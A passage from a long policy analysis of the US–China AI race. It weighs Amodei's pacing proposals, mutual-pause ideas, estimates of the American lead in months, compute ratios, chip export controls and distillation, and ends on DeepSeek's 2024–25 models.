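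The group also considers whether electricity or talent could make up for China's lack of chips. China has plenty of electricity, but that is no help without chips, and the group thinks America can find enough power through 2028. Talent is a more serious possibility. The group argues that even if China had two to four times as much talent as America, good ideas would leak between companies and researchers would still need chips to test them. In its model, a thousandfold increase in top researchers makes progress only 25 times faster, so it concludes that a factor of two to four "barely even registers". That seems too strong. If every doubling of talent helped in the same proportion, those figures would mean that twice the talent speeds up research by about 38 per cent and four times the talent by about 90 per cent. The group's better answer is that it doubts China has such an advantage, because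 America recruits from the whole world.

Its forecast also depends on when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. The group expects this in 2027 or 2028. If it happens in the 2030s, when China may be making many more of its own chips, the group agrees that China will be in a strong position.

Amodei wants an extra year or two, which a lead of three to six months cannot provide. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic describes could, but America might have that lead by 2028, and Amodei thinks a catastrophic swarm could be possible in 2027. In the near term, the democracies could gain a few months at most by themselves. Anything more would require China to join in, or Chinese laboratories to slow down for lack of American models to copy.

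### Slowing down and pulling ahead

Trump and Johnson think a delay of even a few months would give China an advantage. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. He argues that export controls and better security can make up the time lost to pacing. Some of his readers think he worries too much. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that pacing need not end America's dominance because China is too far behind, although NDTV says that China has continuously narrowed the gap.

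Beijing's state-backed Global Times called the essay's plan a "Cold War playbook" for curbing China's AI and keeping it out of global governance.

Sinha mainly criticizes Amodei for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The country could in principle do both. If pacing delayed the United States by four months and controls delayed China by six, the lead would grow by two months. But Amodei also urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", and a country that took this literally would never use any of its lead for safety. The phrase makes sense only as advice about how hard to hold China back.

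The two aims conflict more seriously in the third step, where Amodei needs Beijing's agreement. Sinha cites a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In the outcome it calls Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. Amodei fears this outcome and wants to prevent it by restricting chips. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. Sinha counts three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Lorenzo Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, adds that a government is unlikely to negotiate after being called a "grave danger".

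Anthropic argues the opposite, that talks are most likely to be productive when America has a large advantage, because Beijing would then have more reason to make concessions. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, combines the two views. He thinks China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore threaten to throttle China's AI to get a mutual deal. On his account, the controls are useful partly because America can offer to relax them. Amodei wants to negotiate while "holding the line" on them, which would leave America less to offer.

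### Anthropic's interest in the plan

Anthropic could make a great deal of money from rules like these. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic could lose customers to Chinese models, so controls on chips and distillation would protect its sales as well as the American lead.

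Il Foglio argues that the demand for compulsory evaluators is a classic way of raising rivals' costs, because a burden that Anthropic has already accepted becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that the rules will crush start-ups that cannot afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

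Sinha points out that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which counts against the theory that the company has captured its regulator. The position also has supporters outside the company. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead "to buy more time to manage risks". A commercial motive does not make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason not to let Anthropic choose and pay its own inspectors. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. As Sinha says, the supervisory agency employs bank examiners, and a law could arrange the same for AI.

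### Whether Amodei has shown the danger

Amodei shares Bessent's view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his two reasons. The first is that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". The second is that even if Chinese projects avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of Amodei's essay, which he wrote largely because American companies had failed to prevent such risks.

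Bauschard thinks the second claim is asserted more than demonstrated. He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A country with the best model still needs factories, minerals, energy and engineers to produce drones, and its rival may have more AI at work in the economy. He also notes that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes it would obey the Chinese state.

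Anthropic's May paper answers some of this. It uses the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic also argues that powerful AI could free authoritarian governments from relying on human enforcers, who have always limited how many people a state can watch and repress. Amodei wrote in January that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026).

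The Mythos example describes a specific capability and what China might do with it. It is better evidence for keeping ahead in cyber capabilities than for the claim that a Chinese lead would bring lasting military domination, since defenders can use similar models to find and repair the same flaws. Bauschard agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues. But he doubts that America should seek an overwhelming lead, because Chinese leaders who saw one coming might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American AI effort first.

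## The case for rejecting the race or ending it by agreement

Trump, Bessent and Amodei disagree about pacing, but all three think America is in a race with China and must stay ahead. Some critics answer that the race is mostly a story American companies tell because it is profitable. Others accept that the race is real and want both countries to stop or slow down together. Many people hold both views, although the two aren't fully consistent. If China is not racing, an agreement with Beijing should be easy to reach, but America would hardly need one to slow down.

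### What deregulation would have to achieve

The law professor Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, leaves open whether the race is real. He supposes that it is and asks whether dropping safety rules would help anyone win it. His target is the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any danger the rules would remove, so that a country should win first and regulate afterwards. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". It is the broad version of the argument about China, and Abiri says it depends on three assumptions:

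1. A burst of unregulated speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers down by enough to matter.
3. Getting there first makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of having rushed.

Abiri thinks all three are false. He disputes the idea of a lasting lead by citing Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 9.26 per cent in January 2024 and 1.70 per cent in February 2025. The gap shrank even though private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and only $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. Abiri explains this by the spread of knowledge. Developers released about two-thirds of 2023's foundation models (large general-purpose models) as open source, and 47 per cent of top AI researchers took their first degree in China. Training also gets cheaper. Matching GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000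 two years later.

The Stanford figures are decent evidence that American leads are short, but not that they are about to vanish. The gap was closing by about 0.6 points a month, and at that rate China would have drawn level by May 2025, but American companies were still ahead in late 2026. Gaps in test scores also shrink as both models approach full marks, whether or not the weaker one has caught up in ability.

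Abiri argues that clear rules can speed companies up by removing uncertainty, and he draws many of his examples from other industries, such as finance and cars. He also points out that Chinese developers face rules too. Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while they completed a mandatory security assessment. This is good evidence that Chinese laboratories can't do as they please, but it fits poorly with his claim that rules can speed companies up. However, the assessment delayed the chatbot's release, and a company can keep developing while it waits.

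Abiri argues that deregulation brings no net gain in security because it creates dangers over three periods. In the near term, he argues, it removes protections against cyberattacks and disinformation. Later it helps small groups build biological weapons, and in the long run it pushes rivals into deploying systems that they cannot control. Abiri takes this timeline from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony but reaches the opposite conclusion about speed. Amodei warned in the same testimony that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

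### Short leads and short delays

Abiri's point about short leads is a good argument against sprinting. If China matches each American advance within six months, and the United States drops its safety rules to gain one more month, its lead lasts seven months instead of six, and the risks remain after the lead is gone.

But short leads also make a long pause more damaging, because a six-month stop would erase a four-month lead but barely reduce a four-year one. Abiri's figures are therefore hard to use in favour of a unilateral pause. They are compatible with a rule that delays development by a week or two, because that would leave most of even a four-month lead intact.

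Falling behind would matter less if knowledge leaks in both directions. A Chinese lead would then be as brief as an American one, and American laboratories could learn from Chinese models as Chinese laboratories now learn from American ones. China's habit of publishing model weights would help, but it might not last. Alibaba has already offered its newest model by subscription only, and the Chinese government could tell laboratories to stop publishing if it wanted to protect its lead.

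Abiri himself says that giving up the rules might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its infrastructure, set the world's standards or achieve a breakthrough in defence. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow closely behind an American superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) unless the advantage is immediately decisive. The argument therefore depends on whether a lead of a few months can ever be decisive. Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to think it could be, and test scores from 2024 are not evidence for or against it.

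### What China is racing for

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies frontier AI risk, disputes the claim that China is racing to superintelligence to secure lasting dominance. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he concludes that this claim is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this line with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.

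Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that China's leaders had not made artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a national target, and that most of their influential advisers doubted it was imminent. Beijing mainly wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy could move away from cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the AGI race is among American companies.

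Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives more evidence, though one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote it, so the two sources are not independent. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's compute, as a serious national AGI project would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but they are working with far less money than US companies. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

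Abiri is on the same side of the wider argument but thinks Chinese leaders have a race mentality too. He quotes Xi telling officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. Both accounts can be right, because a government can compete hard over chips, models and factory robots without believing that one superintelligence will decide the whole competition.

This competition is enough to support the case against restraint. The fourth step is only that China would not slow down in turn, and a country that wants AI for its factories has no obvious reason to stop because Washington did. Prasad and Welch worry about economic growth, so they could accept everything Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say about China and still be just as worried. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves call competition between the two countries inevitable for now.

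Their evidence counts more strongly against the idea of a race with a finish line. In 2024 a congressional commission on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. The journalist Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, said this rested on "threadbare evidence". If China is not racing to AGI, the United States does not have to get there first. Public plans would not reveal a secret programme, though, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public".

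Critics of the race also fear that American talk of a race could lead China to join one. Essays in a 2026 collection from Cambridge's Bennett School raise the same worry. In 2025 Washington published an AI plan whose opening line declared a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference just afterwards said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but it is plausible, since Chinese plans cause the same trouble for American advocates of guardrails.

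### What companies used the argument for

Technology executives were making this argument before today's AI models existed. In 2018, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A year earlier, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman had warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company could not keep up without billions of dollars from the government. One official concluded that Altman's warning was a sales pitch.

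Later campaigns targeted particular laws. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to warn Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race in 2025 while its chief executive attacked state AI laws. Lawfare reports that during that year's fight over the ten-year ban on state rules, a technology lobbyist said a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow America down. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman then launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

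Sacks calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In their March 2025 submissions to the White House, AI companies used the argument to support many different policies. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Google likewise asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to find and remove barriers to "rapid AI deployment", though it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful systems quickly. Companies also cited the rivalry on both sides of the debate over export controls. Anthropic said America should keep its chips from China, while Nvidia said America wins by selling its technology to the world.

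All this is a good reason to distrust what the companies say. If OpenAI would say that a rule helps China whether or not it does, its saying so should barely change anyone's mind, but it shouldn't push anyone towards the opposite view either. A lobbyist can be right, and whether a licensing rule would take two weeks or two years doesn't depend on who pays for the advertisement.

People who judge arguments by motive also tend to question only one side's motives. Abiri teaches at Peking University, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, backed some of the think tanks that shaped America's chip controls. A hostile reader could dismiss both on these grounds without learning anything about AI. Karpf likewise notes that people read Amodei's call to slow down as responsible leadership or as salesmanship depending on what they already think of him. Some people who take the Chinese threat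 seriously also have no frontier model to sell. Matheny rejected a pause in 2023 while asking for licensing that many companies did not want. Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, calls the competition real and the risks genuine in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, though he thinks America has built its strategy on an incomplete picture.

### Stopping together

Rendall and colleagues think a race to superintelligence could go badly in three ways: China might win, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of AI. Losing control would be a disaster for both Beijing and Washington, so the two governments have a common interest in avoiding it.

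Some advocates of a pause want countries to stop together. PauseAI, the largest activist group calling for a pause, says it is "primarily asking for an international pause", under a treaty that China would also have to sign. In his book, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence, calls for enough major powers to say they are willing to stop that none of them loses by agreeing. He does not want any country to stop alone and fall behind. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests for a pause, would first seek a conditional promise from company leaders, then one from the United States and China, and then extend the pause to everyone else.

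If both countries stop for the same length of time, the American lead stays the same. But if China secretly continues at a fraction *f* of its normal pace during a pause of *d* months, it gains *f* × *d* months. During a one-year pause, cheating at a quarter of full speed would gain China three months and cut a four-month American lead to one month. During a ten-year pause like the one in the October working paper, cheating at only a twentieth of full speed would gain China six months and put it ahead. A longer pause therefore requires inspections that can detect cheating at a slower pace.

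Rendall and colleagues also argue that a long stop would become hard to enforce, because better algorithms will probably eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and monitoring large data centres will then not be enough. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed where limits on AI fail, because it would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it.

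### The unilateral pause nobody proposed

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks opponents refuse to discuss any of this. His *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a short comic dialogue in which a supporter proposes a deal with China. The supporter suggests that the two countries inspect each other's data centres and agree on red lines for starting the pause and green lines for ending it, and he points out that existing chatbots could keep running. The opponent keeps replying that America must not pause alone. Alexander says almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and that anyone who claims otherwise should name someone who does.

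He is right about the campaigners he quotes and about much of the public debate. The 2023 open letter asked for "all key actors" to stop, and opponents still answered as if America would be stopping by itself. But the better opponents did discuss a mutual pause. Matheny's doubt about a verifiable agreement, for example, is an objection to what Alexander's supporter wants. The supporter also says China has more reason to pause because it is losing. But a pause would leave China in second place, and Salib expects Beijing to reject any deal that does so permanently.

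Some current proposals are also unilateral, though many of these are mild. Anthropic admitted outside evaluators without waiting for anyone in China, and Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety both by itself and with others. Khanna's planned ban on models capable of recursive self-improvement would go further and bind only American developers. The Sanders and Casar bill is close to the example Alexander asked for. It would direct the government to seek international agreements, but American laboratories would have to stop before any were reached. It is fair to call the bill a unilateral pause, even if its sponsors hope that China will follow.

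Campaigners also add to the confusion by asking Washington first. Krueger says he concentrates on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating. That is a sensible reason, but a senator who hears only the demand on America may well think that campaigners are asking nothing of China. Krueger's plan uses the word "conditional", and including it in the bills would clear this up. Congress could require American laboratories to stop on the day that Chinese ones verifiably do. Such a law would avoid Rounds's objection, though Matheny's would still fully apply.

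## How far ahead the United States is

How far the United States could slow down without falling behind China depends on the size of its lead, and people who follow AI closely disagree about how big that lead is. David Sacks said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Two months earlier, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which compared leaderboard scores rather than estimating the lead in months, had concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any US lead". Wilkins quoted that line in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race* to support an even stronger claim.

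### Seven months and 2.7 per cent

The best-known estimate of the American lead in months comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of this index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

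The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released on 24 September 2025, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score on 16 April, so Alibaba was about five months behind. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December, scored slightly lower than Qwen3-Max, and by then o3 was seven and a half months old. The lag grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops suddenly.

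Single scores are also quite uncertain. Epoch AI gives Qwen3-Max a range of 139.8 to 153.2. That is almost a year of progress, because Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The seven-month average is more reliable than any single score.

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). The difference is 39 points, or 2.7 per cent.

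Arena's scores work like chess ratings, where only the differences between scores matter. If one model is *D* points ahead of another, voters should prefer it in a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of comparisons. For a 39-point lead, that is about 56 per cent. The 2.7 per cent gap means very little by itself, because adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce it to 1.6 per cent without changing any of Arena's predictions.

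Voters choose the American model slightly more often than the Chinese one, and the Chinese model does about as well on a broad set of tests as American models did seven months earlier. Both findings can be true because many questions that people ask a chatbot are easy enough for both models, and voters can't reward ability that a question doesn't require.

The Next Web also says the gap has "collapsed" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. But those older figures are differences in test scores, so part of the collapse comes from a change of measure. The previous year's AI Index, which Abiri used, put the gap at 1.70 per cent in February 2025. By that comparison, the American lead grew slightly over the following year.

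### Why the tests disagree

Chinese models tend to trail American ones by less on tests whose questions are public. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that they were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. Private tests deserve more weight because developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen.

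Zhipu's GLM 5.2, released in June 2026, looked about four months behind American models on the tests that the research firm Artificial Analysis used. DeepSeek presented its V4 Pro as roughly equal to the current American models, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it privately and put it about eight months behind, at the level of GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but did much worse in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development.

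CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the answer, and The Decoder suspects it of a political agenda. But Britain's AI Security Institute also tested V4 Pro, along with GLM 5.2, and put them four to seven months behind the best closed models (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). The two institutes also disagree about the trend. CAISI thinks the gap is widening, while the British institute thinks it is narrowing, having estimated it at six to ten months for most of 2025. Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant.

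A model can also lead in one field and trail in another. Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its release in July 2026, the first Chinese model to do so. Chris McGuire said in a discussion for the Council on Foreign Relations that American and British officials then assessed it together and concluded that it was about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. That assessment is a better guide to the threat of Chinese cyberattacks than the leaderboard, which is more useful for choosing a coding assistant.

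By November the American companies had moved further ahead on at least one measure. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that somewhat disadvantaged Chinese models, so part of this gap may come from the new scoring. Epoch AI put Zhipu's newer GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, close to the long-run average gap.

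Analysts at Recorded Future, a security company, estimated in 2025 that China was three to six months behind the United States and that the gap was shrinking. Most estimates from 2026 put the gap at least that large. The evidence supports a US lead of four to ten months in released models, most likely six to eight, and shows no clear trend.

### Months behind and months to catch up

These numbers measure how long ago the United States was at China's current level. Whether China would catch up during a pause depends on how long China would take to reach the current American level. scaling01 draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The two times are equal only if both countries progress at the same speed.

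America's lead in index points, divided by its own yearly improvement, gives the number of years China is behind, but how long China needs to reach today's American level depends on China's rate of improvement. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 8.7 points ahead of Qwen3-Max. America was improving by 14 points a year, so China was about seven and a half months behind. If China could manage only 7 points a year by itself, it would need about 15 months to reach the level America had already achieved.

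China would need even longer to catch up if America kept improving. If China improved by 20 points a year and America by 14, catching up would take over 17 months. Subtracting the length of an American pause from the lead in months therefore assumes that China would keep advancing at the American rate while America made no progress.

Forecasts about China often estimate how long it will take to match existing American models. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that China would match that month's best American models by early 2027, and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie replied that it wouldn't take that long. Even if Tang was right, China would only have matched the American models of June 2026.

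Measuring the gap in months can also miss a jump by the leader. If an American laboratory released a far better model tomorrow, the gap in points would grow immediately, but China's lag in months would stay the same, because the date when America passed China's current level wouldn't change. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models (mostly Chinese) trailed closed ones by an average of four months in 2026, but also by 8 points, a gain that usually takes the frontier about seven months.

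### Models the public has not seen

Epoch AI dates each model by its public release, so the true American lead is larger than the public one if American laboratories hold back their best models for longer than Chinese laboratories do. ChinaTalk says that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold models for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out, and it therefore adds two months to the American lead. On that estimate, a public lead of seven months would be a true lead of about nine.

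The two months are a personal estimate, but unreleased models clearly matter. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with unusually deep access to the company. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's newest internal models raised an estimate of the pace of AI progress from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times.

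The internal lead matters most if AI begins to improve itself, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model for research. The public lead matters more for sales and for anything outsiders need a released model to do.

### From 16 times the compute to 13 months

Chinese developers say a lack of compute is holding them back. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called it their most significant disadvantage at a summit at Tsinghua University, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Speakers at the summit put the chance of Chinese companies overtaking companies such as OpenAI within three to five years below 20 per cent, and one thought even that might be "highly optimistic".

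The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to turn the difference in compute into months. ChinaTalk describes the estimate, which works like this:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months.
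3. Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation. IFP bases this partly on experiments in which DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones.
4. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch AI observes.

Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so the estimate makes each doubling worth about 3.25 months and an advantage of *R* times worth 3.25 × log₂(*R*) months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* claims that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. By the same formula, that is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

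The answer depends a lot on whose compute one counts. ChinaTalk describes the 16 as a ratio between laboratories, while 80,000 Hours applies it to the two countries. National figures are much lower. The Federal Reserve estimated in October 2025 that America had 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 per cent, according to Just Security. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, relays an Epoch AI estimate that gives America more than seven times as much of the compute supplied since 2022. The same conversion gives very different results for each ratio:

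| Compute compared | American advantage | Implied lead | Left for distillation to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top laboratories (ChinaTalk) | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Chips supplied since 2022 (Banyan Hill) | about 7 times | 9 months | 2.5 months |
| National totals (Just Security) | 5.3 times | 8 months | 1.5 months |

The ratio between laboratories is better for explaining today's models, because a chip that recommends videos for a shopping app doesn't help train a frontier model. But the national totals would be more relevant if China pooled its chips, a possibility the AI Futures Project also considers.

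The second weak point is the share that IFP credits to distillation, since some of the recovered months may come from other kinds of fast-following. Epoch AI gives an example of ideas spreading quickly without distillation: a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. ChinaTalk adds the gains from other fast-following to IFP's 6.5 months, which makes China's lag without American help slightly longer.

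IFP also assumes that Chinese laboratories don't get much more out of each chip than American ones. ChinaTalk defends this assumption by pointing out that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, and that Chinese efficiency gains spread to America. That seems right on average, though neither point rules out a Chinese advantage of a month or two.

Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But his estimate isn't an independent check on IFP's, since he co-wrote its August policy report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026). In it, Fist, Khan and colleagues want Washington to extend the American lead by closing gaps in the chip controls and helping companies stop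 distillation. The 13-month estimate is best read as a rough guide to what compute is worth.

### The chip controls and the ways around them

America's advantage in compute is partly financial, so it would probably have more chips than China even without export controls. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese laboratories lack compute because of both export controls and limited capital. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts.

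The controls began with chipmaking machines. Since 2019, the American and Dutch governments have kept the most advanced ones, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, out of China. The United States added controls on AI chips in October 2022, and in December 2024 it banned sales to China of the fast memory those chips need.

Nvidia responded to the limits by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market. One of them, the H20, was slow at training models but good at running them. Washington restricted it in April 2025 and reversed the decision that summer. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticized officials for taking months to act on such chips despite warnings, and called enforcement of the controls "too little, too late".

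Washington later allowed sales of the much more powerful H200, but Beijing wanted to protect its own chip industry and told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying the chip, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are normally used for games and design and fall just under the American limits.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists three ways for China to close the gap in compute: smuggling chips, using foreign hardware remotely and producing its own chips. 80,000 Hours describes a smuggling network that replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. Enforcement can work against smuggling. When the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia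 and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. The drop shows only that one route narrowed, since smugglers can move to another country.

Renting is the largest channel, and it was mostly legal until November 2026. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Most of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

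The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. The Chinese embassy called the charge entirely unfounded. Since the Commerce Department tightened the rules on rented compute, Zhipu has reportedly had to delay its releases, and data centres in the region have spare chips. Tom's Hardware says China's lag behind the United States could grow to nine months if Chinese laboratories lose access to both rented chips and distillation.

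Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the export controls failed, and good Chinese models seem to support him. RAND answers that controls limit a single training run less than they limit a whole industry. A company with few chips can still put most of them into one good model. That leaves fewer for experiments and for serving customers, and test scores don't measure that shortage.

### What China received and what it can make

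According to a 2025 projection, the United States would add 31 times as much new compute as China in the following year if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling, and only about twice as much if Washington exported chips freely.

The figures for the first half of 2026 are closest to the second of these. According to Banyan Hill, America received 78 per cent of the world's new AI compute, up from about 72 per cent in 2025. That left 22 per cent for everyone else, so America added at least three and a half times as much as China. China has received less than 10 per cent since 2022. If its share in early 2026 was between 5 and 10 per cent, America added roughly 8 to 16 times as much. For the 31-fold advantage, China's share would have to be only 2.5 per cent.

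This still isn't a fair test of what unrestricted exports would do, because Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200. The comparison also overstates the American lead, because chips in Malaysia count as Malaysian even when a Chinese company rents them.

China produces much less AI computing power than it gets from abroad. 80,000 Hours estimates that American output is about 50 times China's, and expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Memory is one of China's main shortages. Huawei, the country's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

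Chinese chips are also individually weaker and harder to combine. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and a slow connection leaves them idle. Huawei has built its own network for this, but according to Epoch AI it reaches less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. Even so, Epoch AI thinks Chinese hardware is catching up.

If China had to depend entirely on its own chips, a 50-fold disadvantage would put it about 18 months behind by IFP's formula. That is in the middle of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, though the estimate applies the formula well outside the cases it was based on. The disadvantage would also take years to grow that large, because China would keep the American chips it already has.

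Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to catch up in chip production over about ten years, while using smuggled chips and American technology to stay one or two years behind instead of four or five. That timetable is consistent with the AI Futures Project's concession that China would be in a strong position if AI did not begin to improve itself rapidly until the 2030s.

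## What the DeepSeek releases of 2025 showed

In the winter of 2024–25, the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to disprove the assumption behind these estimates, that a laboratory with far less compute will stay well behind. DeepSeek, whose controlling shareholder is the hedge-fund founder Liang Wenfeng, released two models that came close to the best American ones and said that training the first had cost less than $6 million. Opponents of regulation, supporters of chip controls and critics of the race all took this as support for their existing views.

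### V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

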